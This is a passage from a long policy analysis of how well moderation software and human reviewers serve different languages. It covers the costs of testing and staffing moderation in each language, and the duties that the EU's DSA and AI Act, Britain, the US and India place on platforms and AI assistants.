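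The Danish centre found that TikTok's Danish-speaking team shrank from 27 to 11 between 2023 and late 2025. Rule changes have also reduced moderation. Digitalt Ansvar, a Danish digital-rights organisation cited by the centre, found that Meta cut the volume of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, after relaxing its policies that January, and a cut that large has little to do with what software can do in any language.

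Replacing reviewers with software would be an improvement wherever the software makes fewer mistakes than they do. The risk is greatest in languages where detection is weakest, as it was in Turkish and Arabic in the Twitter audit, because those languages depend most on people to correct the software. A company that cut reviewers by the same percentage in every language would widen the gap.

### Testing before launch

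Meta describes its checks in its 2025 report. Before launching a new tool, it runs the software on current posts without letting it act, records what it would have done, and has human reviewers judge those decisions. Using current posts is sound because people may no longer write as they did in the training period. After launch, engineers track the number of removals and appeals and the share of appeals that succeed. They investigate abnormal figures, and may send a sample of recent decisions to human reviewers or withdraw the tool. Meta also audits random samples of decisions by software and staff.

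The description's only reference to language is that some tools support specific languages and others work regardless of language. It includes no minimum accuracy for each language and no information on whether a tool that fails in Latvian would still launch in that language. The checks after launch are also weakest for small languages, because a fault in Latvian would barely change a worldwide total and users who rarely appeal produce few of the signals that engineers watch.

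Meta's overall results cannot fill this gap. The company says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content posted to Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. If a language supplied less than 0.1% of that content, Meta could wrongly remove every post in it and the total could still be below 0.1%.

Testing each language properly would cost little compared with employing reviewers. It takes about 200 items to find out whether a tool is twice as likely to make a mistake in one language as in most others. To test for wrongful removals, a reviewer who checks 100 posts an hour could judge 200 removed posts in two hours. Testing for missed hate speech takes longer because testers must first find hateful posts. At the 0.29% prevalence in the Twitter audit, they would need to read about 69,000 random posts to find 200. If three people read each post at the same speed for $20 an hour, the test would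 cost about $41,000 for one language and about $1 million for all 24 official EU languages.

The Twitter audit shows that measuring reliability by language is practical. Tonneau and colleagues paid 36 native speakers between $5 and $24 an hour to label 540,000 tweets, collecting 1.6 million labels. With public and charitable funding, the university team measured performance in eight languages on a platform it did not control. Companies that do not publish such measurements cannot plausibly blame the cost. AI developers such as Anthropic already report their assistants' scores by language.

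Finding enough competent readers is hard in the smallest languages. Meta's one Maltese reviewer could not produce three independent judgements of each post. To get them, the company would have to hire native speakers for a few weeks, as academic teams do.

### What specialists in four languages describe

Staffing figures cover mostly European languages. For low-resource languages, the best evidence on causes comes from interviews that Shahid and colleagues held with 22 specialists. Six worked on Tamil, six on Swahili, five on Maghrebi (North African) Arabic and three on Quechua. Five of the 22 worked for local AI start-ups and two for firms that sell moderation tools and datasets to other companies. The researchers grouped the findings into 23 themes and matched each to a stage in building a moderation system.

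Many of the faults the specialists described would have been cheap to prevent. A company that asked Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they did not understand needed to assign work better. The software that turned a Tamil word for nipples into "sprout" needed testing by a Tamil speaker. The Quechua linguist's tokenizer already existed, so a company only had to use one like it. Researchers could not get old posts because platforms had closed off access.

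Other problems would take longer to fix. More money cannot quickly produce a large body of modern Quechua writing, because the shortage stems from the suppression of the language. Software that identifies languages has trouble with text that mixes Tamil and English, and better-funded teams have struggled with similar text. Past decisions contributed to these technical limits too, though not always those of the companies that now face them.

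The researchers found some participants through referrals, so these accounts may over-represent people with similar views. Three Quechua specialists also cannot represent a family of languages spoken across several countries. The specific faults described are still credible, because the specialists could identify the words, tools and assignments involved.

### Simulating software and reviewers together

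The simulation in the Twitter audit is the most direct attempt to separate technical limits from spending. Tonneau and colleagues asked how much hate speech a platform could stop if software ranked the tweets and people reviewed those at the top, a system similar to those large platforms use. The simulated software scored each tweet for hatefulness and combined that score with the likes, replies and shares the tweet received in its first ten minutes, so that hateful tweets with a growing audience came first.

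Each moderator reviewed 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and three moderators checked every tweet, so each moderator added about 267 tweets (100 × 8 ÷ 3) to the team's daily total. The number of moderators determined how far down the list the team could read. The researchers assumed that the platform removed every hateful tweet the team reached, and calculated the share of all engagement with hateful tweets that this would prevent. They used engagement to estimate exposure because Twitter's data did not include views.

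For staffing, they took the moderator numbers X reported in autumn 2023 and assumed that 31% of moderators worked on hate speech, the share of manual decisions that concerned it in 2024. On these assumptions, the reported staff would have prevented 24.5% of exposure on average across six languages, with substantial reductions in English, French and German and almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. The reduction in Spanish was so small because X had only 25 Spanish-speaking moderators. If 31% of them worked on hate speech, about eight people could check some 2,000 of the roughly 12 million Spanish tweets a day.

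The researchers then estimated the cost of preventing 80% of exposure. They calculated hourly pay by adjusting a US wage of $20 for local prices, which gave $15.15 for German, $5.88 for Turkish and $4.53 for Arabic. Covering all eight languages would cost about $400 million a year, or 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. English alone would cost about $66 million, or 1.3% of revenue, and German about $21 million.

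These costs imply about 1,100 moderators for English and 470 for German, out of 21,665 for all eight languages. English had about half of the tweets but needed only 5% of the moderators. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the high total mainly to Arabic and Turkish, where detection is hardest. When the software ranks tweets badly, hateful ones are scattered through the list, and people must read much more of it to find them. Weaker software therefore raises staffing costs, and a platform that gave each language the same number of reviewers per tweet would still protect Arabic speakers much less than English speakers.

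Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of the limits of detection. Their results support this well for English, French and German. Twitter also seems to have used its existing staff badly. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, and the hateful tweets with the most engagement were, if anything, less likely to disappear. Reviewing tweets in a better order could have reduced exposure without more reviewers.

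For Arabic and Turkish, the conclusion is too strong. Enough reviewers could prevent 80% of exposure in these languages, but this is expensive mainly because the software is poor. A platform would get more protection for its money if it spent some on labelled examples and better models before hiring thousands of reviewers. Platforms also have the least financial incentive to act in these two languages, since the EU and UK fines that Tonneau and colleagues use as a benchmark apply to neither. The cost for all eight languages is above the EU's maximum fine of 6% of turnover but below the UK's 10%.

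### How the assumptions change the result

The largest uncertainty in the researchers' own tests is how carefully people review. The table gives the yearly cost under different assumptions.

| Goal | Reviewers per tweet | Tweets per hour | English | German | All eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 3 | 100 | 1.3% of revenue | $20.7 million | 7.9% of revenue |
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 1 | 100 | 0.4% | $6.9 million | 2.6% |
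| Prevent 80% of exposure | 1 | 200 | 0.2% | $3.4 million | 1.3% |
| Find 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 100 | 8.2% | $13.6 million | 16.6% |

Platforms often use a single reviewer, so the first row may overstate the cost. But the cheaper rows assume that one person, working at up to twice the speed, makes the right decision as often as three reviewers. That is unlikely, because the native speakers who labelled the audit's tweets agreed with each other only moderately.

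Preventing exposure to hateful tweets usually costs less than finding them because a few of them get most of the attention. Two thirds of hateful tweets received no engagement in their first ten minutes, and 11% received 80% of the total. In German, however, preventing exposure costs more. The estimates depend on a handful of popular tweets from one day, so the costs could be quite different on another day. The researchers' range for English is 0.3% to 1.7% of revenue.

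Several assumptions make the simulation too optimistic:

- The costs cover wages only. Training, management, offices and psychological support could easily double them, which would bring the total for eight languages to about 16% of revenue and English to 2.6%.
- The low total depends on low pay in some countries. If Twitter paid every moderator $20 an hour, the total would be about a quarter of its revenue.
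- Reviewers never miss a hateful tweet they read. If they missed one in five, the reported staff would prevent about 20% of exposure instead of 24.5%.
- The platform removes tweets almost immediately. Real queues take longer, and a popular tweet may have reached most of its audience by the time a reviewer sees it.

The measure of engagement has a related weakness. The simulation uses the likes and shares from the same ten minutes both to set a tweet's place in the queue and to measure the harm that removing it prevents. A platform cannot wait ten minutes to see how popular a tweet becomes and also prevent the engagement that occurs during that time. The early figure therefore has to stand in for later exposure, so the simulation will overstate the benefit if many tweets become popular only hours later.

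The staffing figures push the estimate in the other direction. Twitter cut its workforce after the tweets appeared, so it probably had more moderators in September 2022 than X reported a year later. The 24.5% is therefore better read as an estimate of what X's smaller team could have done with those tweets than as a measurement of Twitter at the time. Nobody outside the company can check whether the 31% share holds in every language. Tonneau and colleagues call their costs an upper bound in one place, because of the three reviewers, and a lower bound in another, because they leave out overheads. Both descriptions are reasonable, so the true cost could be higher or lower than their estimate.

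These doubts matter less for English, where protection at 1.3% of revenue could cost three times as much and still be affordable. Equal protection in all eight languages is affordable only if most of the assumptions hold, or if the software improves in the languages where it is weakest.

### Dialects without data

Platforms can reply that the gap is technical in dialects with almost no digital text, and that more hiring would do little until models improve. They can argue that software cannot learn from posts nobody has collected, and that a reviewer hired for "Arabic" may not understand Moroccan slang.

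Native speakers can review posts without training data, however, and their decisions can become training data. Meta says its technology improves after learning from thousands of human decisions, so a company without reviewers in a dialect also lacks examples that would improve its software. The small model that beat GPT-4o in isiXhosa had learned from only about 2,500 labelled tweets in the language. One person could label that many in 25 hours at the simulation's pace, and having three people each label every tweet would take 75 paid hours in total.

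Without software to find likely violations, though, reviewers are much less efficient. If 0.29% of posts are hateful, someone who reads 800 random posts a day will find about two hateful ones. In the Twitter audit, half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so a reviewer who read 800 of those would find about 36. Money spent on reviewers for a dialect with no working software therefore finds roughly a sixteenth as many hateful posts as the same money spent where the software ranks posts well.

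That inefficiency matters less when there is little to read. If people write 20,000 public posts a day in a dialect, 25 reviewers could read them all. Paying them $20 an hour every day of the year would cost about $1.5 million, or 0.03% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Reading the roughly 12 million Arabic tweets posted each day would take about 15,000 reviewers. The reply is therefore weakest for the smallest dialects, where reviewers could replace software altogether, and strongest for large languages with poor software.

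Some problems would remain after hiring. A platform has to recognise a dialect before it can send a post to the right reader, and language detectors often fail on mixed or romanised text. A company could let users choose their dialect in the settings or when they report a post, which would need no new technology but would miss people who don't choose one. Native speakers may also disagree about what is hateful, as they did in Tigrinya and Somali. More examples do not guarantee good software either, since Nigerian Pidgin had about three times as many labelled tweets as isiXhosa but a much lower score. In such cases a platform would have to keep paying people to read posts until the software became reliable.

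## Whether the law requires risk assessment for each language

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to take language into account when they assess risks, but it does not require a separate assessment for each language. This duty covers any language that people use on them in the EU. The platforms, but not the search engines, must also publish figures on moderators and accuracy by language, in practice for only 24 languages. Neither duty sets a minimum quality for any language. The EU's AI Act, Britain's Online Safety Act, US health rules and India's rules for social media each deal with a different part of the problem.

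People often confuse three duties in the DSA. The table follows the text of the law published by the Council of the European Union (2022).

| | Assess risks (Article 34) | Reduce risks (Article 35) | Publish figures (Articles 15 and 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Very large platforms and search engines | Very large platforms and search engines | Most online services for overall figures, very large platforms for figures by language |
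| Languages covered | Any language that affects a risk in the EU | Any language in which the provider has found a risk | Official languages |
| Standard | Diligent, specific to the service, proportionate to the risks | Reasonable, proportionate and effective | Figures for each language, with no minimum score |

### The duty to assess risks

Under Article 34, providers must identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks their services create in the EU at least once a year, and also before they launch a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article names four kinds of risk: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination in Article 21 of the EU Charter, which mentions language; harm to elections, civic debate and public security; and harm to public health, children and people's well-being, including gender-based violence.

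Providers must then consider how five features of the service affect these risks: its recommendation and other algorithms, its moderation systems, its rules and their enforcement, its advertising and its use of data. Only one sentence deals with language, and it requires the assessment to "take into account specific regional or linguistic aspects", including those particular to one member state.

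The law's recitals explain its aims and guide its interpretation but create no duties. Recital 84 advises providers to account for linguistic differences where they exist and to assess whether their moderation tools and resources are appropriate. A classifier that misses most hate speech in Estonian therefore falls within the scope of the assessment, because it is part of a moderation system and raises the risk of illegal content in that language.

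### One assessment or twenty-four

On a strict reading, a provider must assess its risks separately in each language. The word "shall" makes the duty compulsory, and a general statement that the service operates in many languages does not address their "specific" aspects. A provider also cannot know whether a risk differs between languages until it has examined each one. Article 42 already requires platforms to publish accuracy figures by language, so they can hardly object that they lack the data.

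The loose reading treats language as one factor among several, and its best argument also comes from Article 42. That article requires figures "broken down by each official language". Article 34 has no such wording, and lawmakers probably left it out deliberately. To "take into account" something is to consider it, in whatever format suits the case. The assessment must also be proportionate to the risks, and the strict reading would require 96 assessments a year to cover four kinds of risk in 24 languages. Examining each of the service's five features separately would raise that to 480, before adding any unofficial language.

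The text supports a reading between the two. A provider has to examine its languages closely enough to find out where the risks differ and then analyse those cases properly, but it does not have to write 24 assessments. Suppose a platform has native speakers check a few hundred posts in every widely used language, and finds similar results in twenty languages and much worse ones in four. A detailed analysis of the four would meet the duty. An assessment based on English posts would not meet it, even if it noted that the company moderates in many languages. This is an interpretation, and the European Commission, which enforces these duties, or the EU courts could require more or less.

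The strict reading is most persuasive where a provider has little information, because a provider that screens languages for risk with its own classifier can mistake missed violations for low risk. Recital 90 advises providers to use the best available information and to test their assumptions with the groups most affected, for example through surveys or focus groups. Here, that means asking speakers of the languages, including those in which the classifier finds few violations.

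The duty to assess risks before a launch could matter as much as the yearly duty. Meta has said it will replace some of its reviewers with AI systems over the next few years. If this counts as deploying a "functionality" with a critical impact, Meta would have to assess the change first, including its linguistic aspects. But "functionality" could also mean only a feature that users see, such as a new kind of feed. The broader meaning fits the purpose of the article better, because providers must also examine their moderation systems.

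### The duty to reduce risks

Article 35 requires providers to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, tailored to the specific risks they have identified. It lists eleven kinds of measure that providers may choose from, such as devoting more resources to moderation or testing and adapting their algorithms. Because the list is optional, the article does not oblige a platform to hire a Maltese-language reviewer or retrain its software on Latvian posts. It is closest to the view that platforms should put more effort where risks are greater, and it requires less than advocates of equal protection want.

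Two recitals weaken the argument that proportionality favours neglecting small languages, which have few users and bring in little money. Recital 86 relates proportionality to the provider's economic capacity and does not mention its earnings in a particular market. Under Recital 79, providers should consider how many people a harm could affect, but also whether it is irreversible or hard to remedy. A call to violence in a language with 300,000 speakers reaches few people, but it could lead to killings, which are irreversible.

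Testing hate-speech detection with native speakers in all 24 official languages would cost about $1 million, by the estimate given earlier. Employing at least five reviewers per language, enough to keep one on duty at all times, would take 120 people, or about 2% of the reviewers Meta reported for early 2026. A company as large as Meta would find it difficult to argue that either measure is disproportionate, though finding five qualified reviewers for a language may be harder than paying them. A smaller company that had only just reached 45 million users would have a stronger argument.

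The requirement that measures be effective also helps speakers of badly served languages. If a provider has identified a risk in Estonian, software that works only in German does nothing to reduce it. But Article 35 applies to the risks identified under Article 34, so the requirement helps only if the provider has found the Estonian risk. If the provider never looked for it, that failure is a breach of Article 34.

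Providers must also consider how their measures affect freedom of expression. Recital 86 warns against unnecessary restrictions, so a platform with a poor classifier could not simply set it to remove more posts, including harmless ones. It would usually need better software or more people.

### The duty to publish figures

Article 15 requires online services, apart from micro and small enterprises, to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires very large platforms to break these indicators down by official language and to report the number, qualifications and linguistic expertise of their human moderators.

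*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (European Commission, 2024) sets out the template that platforms must use for their reports. For each language, the template has rows for accuracy, precision, recall, the number of measures taken by software alone, and the number of all other measures. Readers can therefore work out how far a platform relies on software in each language. Only some platforms filled in these rows in the first round of reports.

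The template's definitions limit what the figures can show:

- A moderator counts as having enough expertise in a language at level B2 on the European scale. A person at that level can follow the main ideas of a complex text, but may well miss a coded slur or a joke.
- A moderator who speaks several languages counts once for each of them, so the multiple counting that the Danish centre found is now the rule. The total counts each person once.
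- A post in two languages counts under the language of the part that breaks the rule. If a German video has English subtitles and the subtitles are hateful, it counts as English. Platforms leave posts out of the figures by language if only the image breaks a rule.

The instructions for recall are confusing because they ask for "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content". Recall depends on the number of missed posts, and a company that took this wording literally would have none to count. This confusion may be one reason why the recall figures in the first reports seem to come from such different sets of posts.

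Companies must also describe how they calculated the indicators and what data they used, so a vague description of the test posts weakens their compliance as well as making research harder. Another field in the template requires a measure of users' exposure to illegal or rule-breaking content, such as its share of all views. This is close to the prevalence figure that Davy wants, but companies report it as text of at most 5,000 characters, and the template does not ask for a breakdown by language.

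A platform could report that its software catches one violation in ten in Latvian and still comply fully with Article 42. The figure would have consequences under the other two articles, because the platform could no longer plausibly claim to be unaware of differences between languages. A risk assessment that ignored the figure would be hard to describe as diligent.

### Speakers and services outside the rules

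Article 42 refers to the official languages "of the Member States", which are not quite the same as the 24 official languages of the EU. Turkish is an official language of Cyprus, and Catalan, Basque and Galician are official in parts of Spain. Based on this wording, platforms should arguably publish figures for these languages too. In practice, the Commission's template follows the narrower reading. Its rows run alphabetically by language code from Bulgarian ("bg") to Swedish ("sv") and include Irish but not Turkish ("tr"), although public hate-speech detectors did worst in Turkish.

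The argument does not help Arabic speakers, because Arabic is not an official language of any EU country. Their protection under the DSA depends on Article 34, which is vaguer but does not mention official languages. A platform whose software wrongly removes many Arabic posts in France must consider that in its risk assessment. The public may never learn how large the problem is, since the platform does not have to publish figures for Arabic.

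The three duties do not cover users outside the EU, because Article 34 concerns risks "in the Union" and Article 42 covers the service offered there. A better risk assessment can therefore directly benefit a Tigrinya speaker in Stockholm but not one in Mekelle, in northern Ethiopia, even if they read the same posts. The law could still help people abroad indirectly if a company improved its software for everyone, but the company could also limit the improvement to its EU users.

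The threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU can exempt a network that serves a whole country, which its drafters may not have intended. Only Germany, France, Italy and Spain have more than 45 million inhabitants, so a network that served only Polish speakers in Poland could sign up the entire country and still not have to carry out a risk assessment or publish figures by language. It would have to publish overall accuracy figures under Article 15, which for a service in one language amount to the same information. But a regional network with users in several small languages could publish a single average and hide a poor result in one of them.

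### Audits

Each very large platform and search engine must pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. The auditor's conclusion on each duty can be positive, positive with comments or negative. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), one negative conclusion on a legal duty makes the overall opinion on the company's legal duties negative. The company then has one month to explain what it will change, or to justify not following the auditor's recommendations.

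Auditors must check that information the law requires companies to publish contains no material error or omission that could make it misleading. That check should cover the accuracy figures for each language. A thorough auditor would ask which Slovak posts the platform had tested, who had judged them and whether they were representative.

Sampling is the weak point of the audits. If 0.1% of a platform's moderation decisions concern Maltese posts, a random sample of 1,000 decisions will probably include at most one of them. To examine 400 decisions in each of the 24 languages, an auditor would have to sample each language separately, for a total of 9,600 decisions. The audit rules require representative samples and direct auditors to consider minorities and other relevant divisions of the data "as appropriate", which permits sampling by language but does not clearly require it. It is also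 unclear whether an error in Maltese moderation would exceed the auditor's materiality threshold, the point at which a mistake is large enough to affect the conclusion.

The platform also chooses and pays the auditor. The DSA limits this conflict of interest by forbidding fees that depend on the result and by barring firms that in the previous year sold the platform other services related to the audited matters. An auditor may still have little reason to spend money on native speakers in 24 languages if the platform has not asked for it and the rules do not require it.

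### What published assessments can show

Companies publish their risk assessments and audits together, within three months of receiving the audit. The 2026 reports came out at the end of the year. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe these documents as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Their organisation, Tech Policy Press, has connected AI assistants to a searchable library of the documents, so a reader can look for every passage on a given language and check it against the original page.

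A company may have examined a language even if the public version of its report does not mention it. Companies may remove confidential information from what they publish, but must send the full version to the Commission. They must also keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over on request. According to recital 85, these include data on the testing of algorithms. The Commission could therefore ask Meta or TikTok for any Estonian test results, while the public has to rely on the published version.

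Outside reviews have focused on subjects other than language. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society organisations, compared the first two rounds of assessments on elections and civic debate. None of their four tests concerns language, but one is whether outsiders can gauge how well a company's measures work. That test would be useful for languages too, because if a company says it has "strengthened moderation" without giving figures, outsiders have no way to check the claim for Lithuanian.

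The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, must publish a yearly report on the most prominent risks. The law requires the report to present these risks by member state, not by language. This breakdown shows problems in Latvia or Spain but can hide those of Russian speakers in Latvia or Catalan speakers in Spain. The Board may use evidence from outside the companies, and its *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) has an annex of studies by independent experts and civil society organisations. Researchers who measure the language gap could get their results into the official record this way.

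It is uncertain how much that would achieve. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the Board's first report as largely a descriptive compilation that does not deliver the risk-based approach the DSA requires. A report that only collects what companies say about themselves would leave out whatever they left out, including any language they had not examined.

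### Enforcement cases

One formal case refers to language directly. In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election. In *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, it said it would investigate TikTok's recommendation systems and its policies on political advertising. For both, it would examine whether the company had diligently mitigated the risks posed by "specific regional and linguistic aspects of national elections". The DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* describes evidence that paid Romanian influencers got around TikTok's ban on political advertisements.

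The case shows that the Commission treats the sentence on language in Article 34 as enforceable. The case is not about a classifier that works badly in Romanian, though such a classifier could be part of the explanation if TikTok's software failed to recognise paid political posts. The Commission's decision to open proceedings does not establish a breach.

Other prominent cases have concerned different harms. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review by Sarah K (2026) for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes enforcement focused on children's safety and addictive design. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's endless feed could push people into an "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings meritless.

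A newer case against Meta is more informative about how detailed an assessment must be. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not sufficiently assess specific tactics that scammers use repeatedly, such as fake videos of public figures claiming to have made money from an investment. It also found that the risk had stayed largely the same over the company's first four yearly assessments, and that Meta had failed to learn from experience.

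The same reasoning could apply to languages. An assessment that mentions moderation errors in general but does not examine the languages where the company's own figures are poor resembles one that mentions scams without examining how scammers work. A company that reported the same low recall in the same language for four years would be in a weak position. The findings against Meta are preliminary, however, and the company can still reply. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

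Companies can also avoid a decision by promising changes. The Commission has accepted Meta's commitments to make it easier for users in the EU to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Making it easier to complain could raise the published overturn rates in languages whose speakers have rarely appealed, even if the software had not changed.

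### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot to be designated under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

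ChatGPT was designated under the DSA's definition of a search engine, a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), Vermeulen and Lemoine, who argued in 2023 that a chatbot with web access would fit this definition, describe the duties as applying to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU.

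That limit could matter a great deal for languages, because in ISD's test of voting questions, the answers that models probably wrote without searching were the weakest, especially in Spanish. If OpenAI's assessment covered only answers that used search, it could leave out many of the worst ones. The Commission could take a broader view, because it designated ChatGPT as a service. It could also treat the decision whether to search as part of the design of the search function, so that the assessment would cover any tendency to search less often in some languages.

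Article 34 fits the problem of wrong voting information well because it requires OpenAI to assess how its service affects elections and to take linguistic aspects into account. If ChatGPT gave Slovenian voters less complete answers than German voters, the difference would be an election risk that depended on language.

But the public would not learn of it from the figures by language, because Article 42 requires only platforms, not search engines, to publish them. The template likewise marks its language rows "Only for VLOPs" (very large online platforms). Even the platform figures measure how accurately software moderates content, not how accurately an assistant answers questions. OpenAI could therefore comply fully with the reporting rules without publishing any score for its answers in any language.

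If OpenAI uses all the time the rules allow, users may have to wait until spring 2028 to read how its first risk assessment took account of language. The first audit can take until about January 2028, and OpenAI then has three months to publish the assessment and the audit report. The Commission should receive the assessment as soon as OpenAI completes it. Providers of other assistants have these duties only if the Commission designates those assistants or has already designated a service that includes them.

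### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, and its strictest requirements apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, access to public benefits and decisions on asylum.

Several of those requirements are relevant to language, though they don't mention it. Article 10 requires the data for training and testing a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system is intended to be used. The data must also reflect the place and setting of that use, as far as the system's purpose requires. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. Article 13 requires the instructions to include, where appropriate, information on how the system performs for specific groups. A provider that sold a benefits system in Finland but had tested it only in Finnish would have trouble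 showing that it suited applicants who speak Swedish, the country's other national language.

The AI Act is stricter than the DSA in requiring a system to meet a standard before it goes on the market. The standard is only "appropriate" accuracy, though, and the Act does not specify whether it applies to each language separately.

These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the AI Act itself, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The recitals give delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision as the reason.

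Most of the features that show a language gap, including content moderation and general chatbots, are outside the high-risk category. The law also exempts systems that only prepare material for a decision, and recital 53 gives the translation of initial documents as an example. Translation in asylum cases can therefore be exempt, even though it seems to belong in the category. This is a serious gap, because translation errors have counted against asylum seekers. A translation system might lose the exemption if it did more than prepare the file, for instance by scoring how consistent a statement was.

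Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document how they trained and tested a model, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties do not require developers to publish a model's accuracy in each language, although companies such as Anthropic do so voluntarily.

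The Omnibus could make testing easier. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to other AI systems and models, and to the organisations that use them. The way people speak often reveals their ethnic origin, so a company might previously have hesitated to collect the data needed to check whether its chatbot worked less well for speakers of Romani or African American English. The permission covers only strictly necessary processing, and no company has to use it.

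### Britain

The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires services to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content and to take proportionate steps against it. Ofcom, the regulator, recommends steps in its codes of practice. A company that follows the codes counts as complying, and one that does not must show that its own measures are good enough.

Ofcom's first codes on illegal content took effect in March 2025. They recommend that large services and those with several kinds of risk give their moderation teams enough resources and consider the languages of their British users, as identified in the risk assessment. The codes are more concrete than Article 34 of the DSA in connecting language directly to staffing. They also apply to languages without official status, so a service with many Urdu or Polish speakers in Britain should consider those languages.

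Unlike the DSA, the British rules do not require companies to publish moderator numbers or error rates by language. Ofcom can demand information from a company, but an Urdu speaker cannot look up how many moderators read the language. A service could also satisfy the recommendation by considering a language and reasonably deciding that it needs few moderators, and outsiders would struggle to check that decision.

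### Health translation in the United States

US federal rules on discrimination in health care contain one of the most direct legal provisions on machine translation. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted it in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, and it took effect that July. A health provider that receives federal money must have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Instructions for caring for a sick child at home would normally meet all three conditions.

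The rule requires human review however well the software works in a given language. The Seattle results suggest that review would prevent far more harm in Somali than in Spanish, but a hospital must provide it in both. If the rule waived review for languages in which a hospital had shown, on its own documents, that its software matched professional translators, those translators could be freed for the languages that need them. But a waiver would also tempt hospitals to rely on tests too small to detect rare errors.

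In a March 2025 executive order, President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked an order from 2000 that had guided federal agencies on serving people with limited English. The new order left the duty to review translations in place, because an executive order does not repeal a regulation made under an act of Congress. The department could still amend the rule or enforce it less.

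### India

India's Information Technology Rules of 2021 address both language and the accuracy of moderation software, but in separate provisions. An October 2022 amendment requires online services to provide their rules, privacy policy and user agreement in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the Eighth Schedule to the constitution, whichever the user chooses. A provision like this would have helped Facebook's Afghan users, who could not read its rules in Pashto or Dari.

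Under another rule, social media services with more than five million registered users in India should try to use automated tools to identify certain illegal material, such as depictions of rape or child sexual abuse. They must have people oversee these tools and must review them periodically for accuracy, fairness and any tendency towards bias or discrimination.

A fairness review could reasonably compare Hindi with Assamese, but the rule does not require that comparison or publication of the results. Because the rule covers software that removes prohibited material, a review might also focus more on what the software misses than on the harmless posts it removes. Users can therefore insist on reading a platform's rules in their own language without being able to find out how accurately the software applies them.

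India's list of 22 languages leaves people out, just as the EU's list of 24 does. It omits Bhojpuri, which about 50 million people named as their mother tongue in the 2011 census, but includes Sanskrit, which fewer than 25,000 named.

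## Ways to hold providers to account for each language

Existing laws make some providers study or report differences between languages, but they set no minimum quality for each language. Proposals to go further range from publishing better figures to allowing claims for damages. Publishing independently measured error rates has the widest support and would cost a large platform little, but a provider could publish a bad figure and change nothing. Stronger measures have met resistance and delay. Platforms have rejected or ignored nearly all the rulings that a European appeals body sent them in cases brought by three campaign groups. In Kenya, the parties to a case over Facebook's role in the Ethiopian war were still arguing about evidence almost four years after the case began.

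The table shows how supporters of each of the four views would probably respond to eight instruments. The entries are inferences from the reasoning behind each view, not announced positions.

| Instrument | Equal protection | Effort by risk | Better models | Community control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published error rates | Yes | Yes | Yes | If speakers design the tests |
| Minimum standard before launch | Yes | For severe harms | If it lets better software replace worse | If speakers set the standard |
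| Warnings to users | As a stopgap | Yes | Yes | Yes, but they change little |
| Human fallback | Yes | For high stakes | Until software does better | If the reviewers are local |
| Audits and data access | Yes | Yes | Yes | If local researchers get access |
| Appeals | Yes | Yes | Yes | If local people decide them |
| Court claims | Yes | Reluctantly | Reluctantly | Yes |
| Paid local work | Yes | Where risk is high | As a source of training data | Yes, a central demand |

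### Independent tests in each language

An outside body would draw a random sample of live posts in each language, including posts that the software left alone, and pay native speakers to judge them. It would publish precision and recall along with the size of each sample. Davy and Leung both want platforms to publish error figures, though neither insists on outside testers.

Sabadin and colleagues add conditions that make such figures harder to manipulate. They say testers should state who labelled the posts and how they settled disagreements, keep the posts out of training data, and replace them regularly because abusive slang changes quickly. They also want shared test sets that communities own and no single vendor controls.

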